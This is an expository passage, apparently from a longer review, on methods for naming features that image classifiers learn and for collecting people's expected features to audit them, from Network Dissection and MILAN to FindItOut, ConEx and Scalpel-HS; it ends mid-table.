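Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took their words from pictures that people had already labelled for other purposes, without seeing anything from the network. They merged several public collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for 584 objects, 234 parts, 468 kinds of scene, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. For most objects, parts and materials, annotators had marked the exact pixels that show the concept. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture, and a program assigned the colours. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and ignored position, so the pixels of a "left front cat leg" count as both "cat" and "leg".

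A program then does the naming. It runs the Broden pictures through the network and, for each unit $k$, keeps the places where the unit's activation is among its highest 0.5%. On picture $x$, these places form a region $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled as concept $c$, the score is the area that the two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

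This score is called intersection over union. The sums run over all pictures with labels of the same category as $c$. The unit gets the name of its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

For example, if the unit's region and the labelled flashing lights each covered 100 pixels and shared 50 of them, the score would be 50/150, or 0.33. The threshold is so much lower that two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the matches as weak, with an overlap of about 30%, and adds that only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit.

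Some low scores result from how the score is calculated, though. A unit's region covers only about 0.5% of all positions, so if a colour covers 10% of all pixels, even a unit that responds only to that colour can score at most 0.05. No unit can pass the threshold for a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels.

Bau and colleagues checked the names with Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The units came from a version of AlexNet, an early deep classifier, that recognises places. In the highest of the five layers, the workers accepted 71% of the program's names, compared with 91% of names that people had written. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has too few words for simple patterns. These percentages exclude 62 of the 256 units in the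 highest layer and 39 of the 96 in the lowest, for which workers had not accepted the human-written phrase.

Network Dissection is attractive mainly because it can name the units of another network without further human work. But *CoSy* (2024) notes that Network Dissection needs pictures with pixel-level labels, and a unit whose concept is missing from Broden scores badly however clear the concept is. The unit may also get the nearest available name. One unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines" got the name "crosswalk", and an auditor who reads that name would not expect the unit to respond to window blinds.

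### Describing units in free text

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) uses free-form descriptions instead of a fixed list of words. For each unit, the researchers took the 15 pictures that activated it most strongly and highlighted the active regions. Mechanical Turk workers then wrote one sentence summarising everything inside the highlights. The researchers told them that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things.

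Three workers described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents, so all 60,000 took about 500 hours and cost about $4,800. The researchers kept the three descriptions of each unit separate and used them to train MILAN, a model that writes descriptions for the units of other networks.

Free text can express things that no single label from a list of objects and textures would capture. For example, the three workers described one unit as "objects that are in pairs", "the edge of two round things next to each other" and "two of the same object next to each other".

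Workers also choose how general to be. They described another unit as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". Each description may fit the pictures, but they lead to different expectations. The unit should respond to a lamp post if it responds to long, thin objects, but not if it responds to brown snakes. Having three descriptions at least reveals the uncertainty, which someone could settle by testing the unit on new pictures.

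The workers saw only the pictures that activated each unit most strongly, so their descriptions may not fit its weaker responses. They also had to write a sentence for every unit, including any with no recognisable pattern.

A description of a unit doesn't show whether the network relies on that unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes this objection to Network Dissection, and it applies here. The MILAN researchers addressed it by planting a bias in a classifier. They trained it on ten classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training pictures. On test pictures with randomly chosen names in the corner, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text.

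The researchers then searched MILAN's descriptions for "text", "word" and "letter", and found 300 units with matching descriptions among the 1,024 they examined. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. When they applied the same procedure to all units, whatever their descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point. The search therefore found units that mattered, but deleting them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The researchers had also used misleading pictures to decide how many units to delete. When they made that decision without such pictures, the gain was 3.1 points.

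### Naming groups of patches

Describing every unit takes many workers, and an auditor may care about only a few of the descriptions. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for a single user who wants to find out why a network makes errors.

The tool, ConceptExtract, cuts photographs into patches and places patches with similar activations close together on the screen. The user can mark the patches that come from wrongly classified photographs. When the user notices a pattern, they name it, pick four or five patches that show it and as many that don't, and train a small extra network, the concept extractor. The extractor gives every patch a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show the concept. The user then looks for patches where the extractor is confident but wrong, labels some of them and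 retrains the extractor.

With Zhao and colleagues' settings, defining a concept requires 22 patches that show it and 22 that don't, over four rounds. In their example, each round of training took about 50 seconds. One person decides what the concept is, so there are no answers to combine. The tool then computes TCAV scores for the concept and shows how accurate the network is on photographs that contain it.

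In an ImageNet classifier, the concept "human face" was important for identifying the tench, a fish. SECA had given the same result for a second network, and the method of Bianchi and colleagues, described below, gave it for a third. The agreement between three methods makes it more likely that these networks really use the anglers in the photographs.

Another network, which marks lost cargo and other obstacles on the road, sometimes missed objects in the shadow of a tree. A user could check whether this was a coincidence by creating the concept "shadow", and the network did perform worse on photographs with shadows. Zhao and colleagues then added artificial shadows to the training pictures. The intersection over union between the predicted and the true cargo rose from 50.6% to 53.1%, and in a second network from 57.4% to 58.6%.

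This suggests that the concept was useful but doesn't prove that shadows caused the errors. In the first network, the score for the road rose much more, from 75.8% to 83.6%, although the researchers had drawn the shadows across the cargo. Part of the improvement may have come from more varied training pictures in general.

The concept extractor works from the activations of the network under study, so if it keeps failing on a concept that people find easy, the network may barely represent that concept. With the road network's activations, only about half of the 50 patches that scored highest for "dog" showed dogs. With activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier, about 90% did. The road network had learned to separate obstacles, road and background, which doesn't require distinguishing dogs from other obstacles.

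The user still has to notice a pattern before naming it. If users search by looking at errors, implicit failures will be easy to miss, as they were in the bird-debugging sessions. Zhao and colleagues tested the tool through their own case studies and walked one industry expert through it in a video call. They did not test whether two users would find the same concepts or give them the same names.

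### Guessing the class from a fragment

SECA's annotators saw the whole photograph, so they could write "long hair" when the map highlighted only part of the hair. Bianchi and colleagues avoid this with a game, Deep Reveal, in which players see only the highlighted region, guess the class from a random selection, and then type the features that helped. If the region shows a piece of a football pitch, a player should write "grass", whereas someone who saw the whole photograph might write "soccer field". Stuck players can uncover more of the photograph up to five times, but they lose points for it.

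The fragments show what the network detects at different layers. For each layer, a program groups the channels that are active in the same part of the photograph, merges each group into one map, and computes how much the group contributes to the prediction. Bianchi and colleagues did this for nine layers of a VGG-16 network and 50 correctly classified photographs, which gave 1,954 maps, or about 39 per photograph. Most of the 210 players who labelled the maps were computer engineering students.

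To combine the answers, a program removes the class name and groups words with similar meanings. It scores each label by how often players gave it, minus 0.1 for every hint they had used. If a label came only from players who guessed wrongly, its score is reduced to a quarter. The three highest-scoring labels describe the map. The grouping has some of the same problems as SECA's, and in one example it kept "cross" and "crucifix" apart.

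A more serious drawback for an auditor is that players want to guess the class, so they mention whatever identifies it to a person. On a photograph of a church, one map mainly covered the sky, but the players' labels included "steeple" and "cross". If a network recognised churches by the sky, labels like these would wrongly suggest that it used the steeple. The penalty for hints helps when some players can guess without them, but it helps less when the fragment shows only sky, because everyone then has to uncover more of the church.

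Some players also didn't know the names of the features they saw. Bianchi and colleagues suggest including experts, but warn that relying on them too much could make the network's features seem more specific than they are. For example, an ornithologist might write "primary feathers" for a region where the network detects only a striped texture.

In their 2026 workshop paper, Bianchi and colleagues switch from asking people for words to giving them a multiple-choice task. A program extracts the concepts as groups of patches, and participants see one picture and choose which of three groups it belongs to. The 216 participants scored 94.9% with the new method and 69.3% with CRAFT.

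As in the experiments on single units, people can score well here without putting anything into words. The comparison also favours the new method, because it merges similar concepts and discards incoherent ones. Some of the CRAFT concepts overlapped, and a participant who has to choose between two near-identical groups will often be wrong. Bianchi and colleagues leave naming to future work and suggest an automatic method for it.

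### Collecting concepts without the network

People can also supply concepts for a set of pictures without seeing what a network has learned from them. According to Bianchi and colleagues, Mishra and Rzeszotarski developed a crowd task in 2021 in which people outline the features needed to identify a class. The answers show how people recognise a class, such as ambulances, but researchers still have to connect those answers to the network.

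Mishra and Rzeszotarski built explanations from such concepts and tested whether they helped people estimate a model's predictions. The explanations worked best when they balanced coarse and fine-grained concepts. For an ambulance, "vehicle" would probably be too coarse to help much, while a list of every bolt and stripe would be hard to use.

Tests like this are most informative on pictures that the model gets wrong. When the model is right, people can predict its answer by recognising the ambulance themselves, even if the explanation has taught them nothing about the model.

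Outlines also can't capture features that are missing from a picture. In *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, 75 people labelled 20 photographs and justified their labels in their own words. In 26% of the explanations, they mentioned concepts that were not in the picture. For example, someone might call a vehicle a van because it has no flashing lights. People also often combined concepts logically, but mostly left the combinations implicit. SECA handles absent features by adding NOT columns to its table afterwards.

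### Asking only for a judgement

In some tasks, workers choose from fixed answers instead of writing words. For Salient ImageNet, a dataset from 2022, workers marked features as part of the object or as spurious. In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) used yes-or-no answers from 5,893 Mechanical Turk participants to correct networks, a method they call CRAYON.

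One of the three datasets in the CRAYON study contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training photographs, most waterbirds are in front of water and most landbirds are in front of land, so networks learn to use the background. Two workers looked at each photograph with its GradCAM map and answered the question "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" The map counted as relevant if both said yes and irrelevant if both said no. CRAYON ignored the maps on which they disagreed.

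Lee and colleagues then trained the network further, with two penalties added to the usual one for wrong predictions. Write $M$ for the map that the workers judged and $M'$ for the network's current map of the same photograph, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a relevant map, the penalty adds up over all positions $(h,w)$ the highlighting that falls outside the old highlight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} = \sum_{h,w} M'_{hw}\,(1 - M_{hw})$$

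For an irrelevant map, it adds up the highlighting that remains inside the old highlight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{irrel}} = \sum_{h,w} M'_{hw}\,M_{hw}$$

The test measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background. In the worst of the four groups, CRAYON raised accuracy from 28.4% to 72.3%. The best method that used outlines or boxes around the relevant region reached 66.4%. With judgements on only 500 of the 4,795 training photographs, which takes 1,000 answers, CRAYON reached about 70% in the worst group.

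Using only the relevant maps gave 67.4%, and using only the irrelevant ones gave 46.6%. The difference makes sense, since marking a map as irrelevant rules out one region but doesn't show where the network should look.

In another version of CRAYON, workers judged three patches that strongly activate each unit, and Lee and colleagues deleted the units for which most answers were no. For the bird network, they deleted 1,034 of the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer and then retrained the last layer. Accuracy in the worst group was 69.0%, and 76.0% when they combined the two versions.

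These improvements are good evidence that the judgements were useful, and stronger evidence than agreement between workers would be. But the judgements give an auditor little to read, because workers mentally compare what the network highlights with what they expect and record only their answers.

The question about birds specifies the expected feature only as "the bird", so the answer is yes whether the map highlights the beak or a patch of plain feathers. Another of the networks detects smiles. For that one, workers saw a face with the important regions highlighted and answered "Can you determine if the person in the image is smiling?" This question doesn't specify a feature, so one worker might say yes because of the mouth and another because of the eyes. If two workers disagree, we can't tell whether they read the map differently or expected different features.

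Decisions are also hard to revisit without a record of the names. If the auditor later decides to accept the cactus as a relevant feature for the Gila woodpecker, they can update the list of expected features and compare it with the table of names again. With only yes-or-no answers, workers would have to judge the maps again, because a "no" could mean that the map highlighted a cactus or the sky.

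### Features that have no name

Parikh and Grauman's *Interactive Discovery of Task-Specific Nameable Attributes* addresses the problem that people may have no word for a useful feature. It extends a method they published in 2011. Their classifiers used measurements such as colour and overall layout rather than features a neural network had learned, but the same problem arises with directions in a network's activations.

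Parikh and Grauman's program looks for a direction that separates the classes its classifier currently confuses. It shows an annotator pictures sampled along that direction, for example from plain animals to spotted ones. The annotator either names what changes ("spotted", "smiling") or rejects the direction as unnameable. The program adds each named direction to its vocabulary, retrains the classifier and looks for the next one. It also learns from earlier answers which directions people can probably name, and skips the others to save the annotator's time. To evaluate this, Parikh and Grauman collected about 25,000 judgements from Mechanical Turk workers, with 20 people judging each direction.

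With the same human effort, this program collected more named directions than one that ignored nameability, and classified new pictures more accurately. Its directions also tended to separate the classes better than attributes from a hand-written list. But Parikh and Grauman treat the accuracy of a classifier that uses every direction, named or not, as an upper bound, and describe the loss from dropping the unnamed ones as a compromise. An explanation that lists only named features may similarly leave out part of what a network uses.

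How much of a network's learning we miss by naming its individual units can depend on how the network arranges its features. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet with random mixtures of all 256. The next layer can undo the mixing exactly, so the predictions need not change, but the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. A network may therefore distinguish crosses from stripes without having a unit that anyone would call "cross".

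The tasks handle such features differently:

| Task | What people see | What they produce | A feature without a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Photographs, without the network | Labelled regions | Gets no name, or the nearest one in the list |
| MILAN's annotations | 15 pictures with active regions highlighted | A sentence | Gets a sentence anyway |
| ConceptExtract | Patches arranged by similarity | A name and example patches | Can still have examples under a made-up name |
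| Deep Reveal | A fragment of a photograph | A guess and the features behind it | May get the name of something nearby |
| Outlining features | Photographs, without the network | Outlines of useful features | Appears only if people use it themselves |
| Parikh and Grauman's task | Pictures along one direction | A name or a rejection | Gets a rejection |
| CRAYON | A photograph with its map | Yes or no | Gets a judgement but no description |

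If a ConceptExtract user groups example patches that share a peculiar texture and names the texture "pattern 3", TCAV can use those patches to test the concept just as it tests "stripes". However, the name will mean nothing to a reader who hasn't seen the patches.

The option to reject a feature is also worth copying, because it shows how often people can't name one. Suppose workers label some of an ambulance classifier's highlighted regions "cross" or "stripe" but can't name one third of the regions. An auditor who knows this will be less likely to assume that the network relies only on sensible features just because "sky" isn't on the list of names.

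## How people's expected features are collected

An auditor who knows that an ambulance classifier relies on crosses, stripes and sky still needs a list of expected features to compare them with. In the bird-debugging sessions, the researchers wrote that list themselves. Tocchetti and colleagues found few attempts to collect such lists. However, they excluded papers that require specialist knowledge, such as those on health care, and medical experts often write down their criteria.

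The list of expected features can come from experts' criteria, games, similarity judgements or a language model. People can also point out what matters in one photograph at a time, as in the SHOULD-KNOW task of the Scalpel-HS system and the ClickMe game.

### Verbosity

Someone asked to list the features of an ambulance will probably write down a few obvious ones and stop. Verbosity, a game that von Ahn, Kedia and Blum introduced in 2006, collects such facts while people play. One player sees a secret word and fills in sentence templates as hints to help a partner guess it. For "milk", the hints might be that it is white and that people usually eat cereal with it. The first player sees the guesses and can mark them as hot or cold. False hints make the partner less likely to guess the word, so players have a reason to enter true ones. About 85% of the facts collected were correct.

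Games can also collect facts on a large scale. In *Large-Scale Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge via a Quiz Game*, Otani, Kawahara and colleagues report collecting more than 150,000 unique facts from over 70,000 smartphone users in eight months.

A list of true facts about an object has two limitations for an auditor. It can include facts that don't help to distinguish the object from similar ones, such as that an ambulance has wheels, which is also true of a van. It also records only what the object has. If a network relies on a cactus to recognise a woodpecker and the list doesn't mention cacti, the auditor can't tell whether people would reject the cactus or just never thought of it.

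### FindItOut

*Ready Player One! Eliciting Diverse Knowledge Using A Configurable Game* (Balayn, He and colleagues, 2022) presents FindItOut, a game similar to "Guess Who?" that was designed to fill both gaps. Two players see the same board of 8 or 16 cards, each showing the name and picture of an object or other concept. Each player has one secret card and tries to identify the opponent's.

The players take turns asking questions. The asker chooses one of eight templates, such as "Does your card have a ...?" or "Can your card be found at ...?", and completes it with up to five words. Players can't use words that share a root with a card on the board, so nobody can ask "Is it a bird?" if one card is a bird. The opponent answers "yes", "no", "maybe" or "unclear", and the asker turns over the cards that the answer rules out. After two questions each on the small board, or three on the large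 one, a player may guess.

Lying would help a player win, so the game reveals both secret cards at the end and lets players report wrong answers. The researchers discard the reported turns.

A program turns each move into statements. Suppose the asker asks whether the card has a flashing light, hears "yes", and turns over the van and the taxi but leaves the ambulance and the fire engine. From this move, the program records which of the four vehicles the asker expects to have a flashing light, and whether each pair of them differs in that feature.

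| Kind of statement | Example | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|
| An object has a feature | An ambulance has a flashing light | 5% |
| An object lacks a feature | A van has no flashing light | 7% |
| A feature separates two objects | A flashing light separates ambulances from vans | 22% |
| A feature does not separate two objects | A flashing light doesn't separate ambulances from fire engines | 67% |

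Most of the statements are about pairs because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of objects. A question that splits a board of eight cards evenly gives 8 statements about single objects, 16 about pairs that differ and 12 about pairs that don't.

The statements record what the asker believes about the cards, whereas the opponent answers for only one of them. So if the asker forgets to turn over the taxi, the program records that taxis have flashing lights. The researchers excluded players who didn't turn over cards correctly.

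Balayn and colleagues recruited 125 players through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The players earned £2.50 for playing at least five games and 15 pence for each win. Their 2,430 rounds produced about 161,000 statements. The researchers put the rate for one set of boards at 13.9 statements per minute, more than ten times Verbosity's. But Verbosity collects only facts about single objects, and only about an eighth of the statements from those boards are of that kind. Much of the advantage therefore comes from pairing cards automatically.

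### How correct and complete the game's statements are

Five of the paper's authors rated about 4,000 statements about single objects. They found 95.6% meaningful, and 90.6% of those correct. Statements about what an object lacks were correct slightly more often than statements about what it has (92.1% and 88.8%). Statements about features that separate two objects were correct 76.2% of the time. A lower rate is expected for these because such a statement is wrong if either half of it is wrong.

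However, the raters often disagreed about which statements were correct, so the 90.6% figure depends a good deal on who did the rating. Their agreement was 0.37 for correctness and 0.91 for whether a statement was meaningful, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Players found less obvious features as a game went on. At first, they mostly asked what kind of thing the card was. Later, they had to tell apart cards that remained because they had a lot in common, and the statements became more specific and less typical. The raters judged 38.3% of the statements to be highly tacit, meaning that people know them but would struggle to put them into words or wouldn't readily think of them.

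To see what the game misses, the researchers put pairs of words from an existing dataset on the boards. The dataset lists features that separate the two words in each pair, such as "urine", which separates "kidney" from "bone". The players' statements covered 859 of these 2,987 features, or 28.8%. Yet for all 1,649 pairs, players made at least one statement that separated the two words. Most pairs of things differ in many ways, and the dataset and the players had sampled different ones. There were only about four games per board, so more games would probably have raised the share of features covered. Even so, an auditor shouldn't treat a feature as unexpected just because it is missing from a list of this size.

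Much of what players know about an object can't appear in a photograph. About half of the questions used the templates for what something is, what it can do or what people use it for. An elephant is a herbivore, for example, but no saliency map could highlight that fact. An auditor would have to remove such statements or use only the templates for parts, properties, materials and places.

A true statement is also not necessarily an expected feature. Players said that camels are found in Africa, and the raters accepted this, but a network that recognises camels by African scenery would do badly on photographs from a zoo. FindItOut only collects statements about what is true of an object, not what a classifier should use, so someone still has to decide which true statements belong on the list of expected features.

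The choice of cards also affects which features players mention. A player who sees an ambulance among vans will ask about flashing lights, but one who sees it among fire engines will ask about something else, because fire engines have flashing lights too. SECA's typicality scores also depend on which classes are compared. The simplest solution is to fill the board with the classes that the network has to tell apart. Hu, Balayn and colleagues describe an earlier version of the game in *FindItOut*. It was also meant to collect differences that people know but rarely state, such as that a cappuccino contains milk and an americano doesn't.

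### Written expert criteria

Few game players could say how a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, differs from a harmless mole, but dermatologists have already written down the differences. Their ABCDE rule lists the warning signs as asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a diameter above six millimetres and evolution (change over time). They also have a seven-point checklist for moles seen through a dermoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Each of three major criteria, such as a blue-white veil over part of the mole, counts for two points, and each of four minor criteria, such as irregular streaks, counts for one. In the original version, a total of three or more points suggests melanoma.

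Checklists like these are close to what an auditor needs because they are short, each entry has a name and a definition, and experts wrote them to tell one diagnosis from another. Their point values also give a rough order of importance, which the auditor can compare with typicality scores. If a network relies heavily on irregular streaks and not at all on the blue-white veil, it has reversed the experts' order.

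Some criteria can't be checked in a single photograph. It doesn't show whether a mole has changed, and it shows the diameter only if it includes something for scale, such as a ruler. The ruler could then become a spurious feature if doctors measure suspicious moles more often than harmless ones. The checklists don't include warnings against relying on rulers, pen marks or hospital tags, because doctors already know that these aren't symptoms.

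If the auditor treated everything missing from the checklist as suspicious, they would catch the ruler but also raise false alarms, because doctors use signs that aren't on the checklist. For example, dermatologists also compare a mole with the patient's other moles and worry if it looks different. The criteria also describe the disease, so they include little about how harmless moles look, but a network may recognise harmless moles by features of their own.

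Experts and crowd workers also use different vocabularies. A worker without medical training who labels a highlighted region might write "brown" or "edge" where the experts' checklist says "irregular streaks". The worker's labels would then not match the checklist, even if the network used exactly the features the experts recommend. Either the labellers need training or someone has to translate between the two vocabularies.

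### Similarity judgements and the odd-one-out task

Games and checklists rely on people to state what they know. Hebart and colleagues (2020) instead inferred this knowledge from people's choices. They used THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. Participants saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out.

The property people use to compare two objects depends on the third. Given a fire engine, a strawberry and a van, most people would leave out the strawberry, because the other two are vehicles. If a white pillow replaces the van, they might leave out the pillow, because the other two are red. Many such choices together show which properties people use to group objects, even though nobody has named any.

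To extract them, a program gives each object $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$, none of them negative, with one number for each dimension. It measures the similarity of two objects by multiplying their numbers dimension by dimension and adding up the results, written $x_i \cdot x_j$. The model's probability that people leave out object $k$ and keep $i$ and $j$ together is

$$P(\text{leave out } k) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

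Suppose there are only two dimensions, which turn out to mean "vehicle" and "red". The fire engine has the numbers (2, 1), the van (2, 0) and the strawberry (0, 2). The similarity is 4 for the fire engine and the van, 2 for the fire engine and the strawberry, and 0 for the van and the strawberry. The formula predicts that 87% of people will leave out the strawberry, 12% the van and 2% the fire engine.

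The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the predictions fit the participants' choices. A penalty on large numbers pushes most of them to zero, so each object ends up with nonzero numbers on only a few dimensions. Hebart and colleagues obtained 49 dimensions from about 1.46 million choices. To name a dimension, people look at the objects with the highest numbers on it and say what those objects have in common, such as being food. So the names still depend on someone's interpretation, as do the names for the image patches that ACE finds.

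The same task works for a network, because a program can compare the network's activations for three photographs and pick the one least like the other two. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares networks' dimensions with people's. Many of the networks' dimensions were interpretable and appeared to match human ones. But people relied mainly on semantic dimensions, such as what kind of thing an object is, whereas the networks relied much more on visual ones.

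A direct comparison also showed that the networks only approximated the human dimensions. The networks' dimensions were not as consistent as one would expect if each stood for a single property. For example, the top objects on a network's dimension might all be animals, so people would name it "animal", while some animals further down get lower numbers than some tools. An auditor who compared only the names would count this as a match with the human dimension "animal".

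The odd-one-out task can reveal expected features that people wouldn't think to mention, because they don't have to put anything into words. However, 49 dimensions for 1,854 objects are too coarse for most audits. For example, an ambulance and a van would both score high on a dimension for vehicles, but the auditor wants to know what separates them. Collecting new choices using only photographs of ambulances and vans might help.

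The features people use to group objects may also differ from those they want a classifier to use. Someone who groups a strawberry with a fire engine because both are red wouldn't necessarily want a network to recognise fire engines by their colour. The networks' bias towards visual dimensions is therefore not a fault in itself. An image classifier receives only pixels, and most people would accept visual features such as stripes and flashing lights.

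### Lists written by language models

The easiest way to get a list of concepts is to ask a language model for one. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and for collections of bird and dog photographs. It used the lists as a vocabulary for explaining networks, but such lists could also serve as expected features, because the language model produces them without information from inside the network.

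GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the first version of the list. For the golden retriever, it listed "floppy ears", "thick tail", "wavy fur", "friendly expression" and "athletic build". A second program, which outlines the parts of a picture that match a text description, then searched the photographs for each concept. The researchers kept concepts that this program found in at least 15% of a class's photographs and that overlapped sufficiently with the outline of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, or fewer than four per class on average unless classes share them.

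In a user study, 58 participants rated the lists for ten ImageNet classes from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts corresponded to the class. Elisha and colleagues conclude that the method produces suitable vocabularies without manual work. The ratings suggest that the lists contain few absurd entries. But the researchers report no ratings of other lists for comparison, such as ones written by people, so it is hard to say how good 8.5 is.

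The ratings also can't show whether a list is complete, since a list with a single correct entry could score 10 for correspondence. Participants who read "floppy ears" and "thick tail" can easily confirm that golden retrievers have them, but to notice missing features they would have to think of them unprompted, which wasn't part of their task.

GPT-4o's concepts for the red-winged blackbird show how this can go wrong. They include "red shoulder patches", "yellow wing bar" and "black plumage", which describe the adult male. The female is brown and streaked, with no bright red patches. The same problem arose with the pine grosbeak in the bird-debugging sessions. An auditor who compared a network that recognises only male blackbirds with GPT-4o's list would find that they match and miss the fault.

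Elisha and colleagues also measured how much of the object's area the concepts covered, which gives some indication of how complete they are. The ImageNet concepts that passed the filter covered an average of 37%, compared with 49% for dogs and 68% for birds. Area is a crude measure, since a small beak can matter more than a large wing. Still, if the concepts leave most of the object uncovered, a network could easily rely on a legitimate feature that isn't among them.

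The filter makes the lists less suitable as expected features. It requires overlap with the object, so it tends to remove anything in the background, including settings that an expert might accept. These thresholds also gave the explanations that best matched a network's behaviour. Looser ones left 5,835 concepts and stricter ones 1,022, and both did worse. That is a good reason to use these thresholds for explaining a network, but if the network's behaviour influences the list of expected features, a feature that the network ignores could be removed before anyone notices that the network should have used it.

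A better test of completeness would be to have people write their own lists of features first and then count how many the language model had missed. FindItOut's low coverage of an existing dataset suggests that relying on any single source is risky.

### Whose expectations count

The raters of the FindItOut statements disagreed although they all worked on the same project. Balayn and colleagues say this is because the task is subjective, since what people consider true depends on their experience. Raters from more varied backgrounds might agree even less. The raters also judged about 14% of the statements to be biased, meaning that they hold only in certain contexts. For example, the statement that crabs have big claws is true only of some species.

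The usual remedy is to accept a statement only when several people have made it independently, as the ESP game does. FindItOut had too few games for this. Between 91% and 97% of its statements occurred only once, so most rest on one player's judgement.

Requiring agreement works well for common knowledge but can remove expert knowledge. If a hundred people describe the pine grosbeak, most who know the bird will probably say that it is red, and if only one ornithologist adds that the females are yellow, that feature will be discarded. For bird species or skin cancer, it makes sense to let experts decide which features to keep, because they also decide which label is correct.

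Who counts as an expert is less clear for everyday scenes. In the *Faulty or Ready?* interviews, the hypothetical network had to recognise rooms in blind people's homes. Many British homes have the washing machine in the kitchen, but most American homes don't. Americans listing the expected features of kitchens might leave out the washing machine, or even call it spurious, and a network for British users would then fail the check for using a sensible feature. The same problem arises with the auditor's ambulance, because ambulances in some countries carry a red crescent instead of a red cross.

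None of the methods handles such differences well. Balayn and colleagues required their players to be proficient in English and analysed everyone's statements together. The odd-one-out model fits one set of dimensions to all participants, so a minority's way of grouping objects has little influence on the result. When a language model produces the list, we can't tell whose expectations it represents. Elisha and colleagues warn that the model may pass on societal biases and advise particular care in applications where fairness is critical.

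An auditor can at least record who supplied each expected feature and keep separate lists for experts, lay people and each country. If a network uses a feature that only experts list, the auditor probably has little reason to worry. If lay people list the feature but experts reject it, as might happen with the red of the grosbeak, the auditor should ask the experts why. When the lists differ by country, the relevant list is the one from the people who will use the network.

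## Tests that compare learned features with expected ones

An auditor with names for the features a network uses and a list of those it should use can compare the two. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers supply both for the same photographs. The researchers built a system called Scalpel-HS to explain "unknown unknowns", the high-confidence errors that one practitioner in the bird-debugging sessions cared about most.

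In their main example, a network labelled a kitchen "conference room". The saliency map highlighted a chair and the ceiling, which explains part of the mistake. The network also didn't use the microwave, oven, counter or sink, but the map alone doesn't show this. Its dark regions also contain many things no one would expect the network to use, so a person has to identify which ones should have mattered.

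### The two tasks in Scalpel-HS

In the SHOULD-KNOW task, workers see a photograph and its correct label. To give them a starting point, a program proposes objects and relations it has detected, such as "oven in room". The program makes many mistakes, so workers first mark each proposal as right or wrong. They then rate how relevant each concept is to recognising the scene, from 1 to 20, and add missing concepts by naming them and drawing a box. Finally, they pick the smallest set of concepts that would be enough to identify the room. For a bedroom, this set should include the bed but not the carpet.

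The REALLY-KNOWS task is close to SECA's labelling task, but workers also name relations between the highlighted objects and rate how relevant each concept is to the scene.

Scalpel-HS combines the answers into triples of the true label, a signed concept, and the predicted label. A plus marks a spurious concept, so ⟨conference room, +sofa, living room⟩ means that the network mistook a conference room for a living room because of a sofa. A minus marks a missed concept, so ⟨kitchen, −oven, conference room⟩ means that the network mistook a kitchen for a conference room because it missed the oven.

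The term "missed" can be misleading, because the network may still have responded to a missed feature. The companion page to *What Should You Know?* shows a living room that a network labelled "dorm room", with the triple ⟨living room, −sofa, dorm room⟩. According to the page, the sofa counted as evidence for a dorm room. The network had therefore responded to the sofa but had not learned to associate it with living rooms.

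Describing every photograph would take too much work, so workers describe only 300. A program groups photographs that look alike and contain similar objects and relations, then selects the 300 so that the others are as similar as possible to the nearest selected one. If the workers find an error in one of the 300, Scalpel-HS flags the other photographs in the same group on which the network is very confident, on the assumption that they share the error and its cause.

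### Results on nine kinds of room

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues tested Scalpel-HS on two networks, ResNet and DenseNet, that recognised nine types of indoor scene, including kitchens, bathrooms and kindergartens. The training photographs came from the PLACES collection, and the test photographs came from both PLACES and a second collection, MIT67.

The researchers planted nine biases by changing which concepts appeared in the training photographs. To make beds a spurious feature, they removed beds from every class except bedrooms, so that the network would mistake other rooms with beds for bedrooms. To make the network miss ovens as a feature of kitchens, they removed ovens from kitchens but not from other rooms.

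They write that they confirmed the biases by seeing signs of overfitting in the performance figures during training. This is weak evidence, because a network can overfit without learning the planted feature. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a stricter check for models that classify sounds, similar to Kim and colleagues' test with captions. The researchers require an explanation to name the planted sound only if the model performs significantly better with that sound than without it.

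The main measure for Scalpel-HS was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged photographs that really are such errors) and recall $R$ (the share of the errors that were flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The strongest earlier method, UUB, groups photographs and learns which groups to search for errors.

| Cause of error | Network | Photographs | UUB | Scalpel-HS | Gain |
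|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious concept | ResNet | PLACES | 0.472 | 0.648 | 37% |
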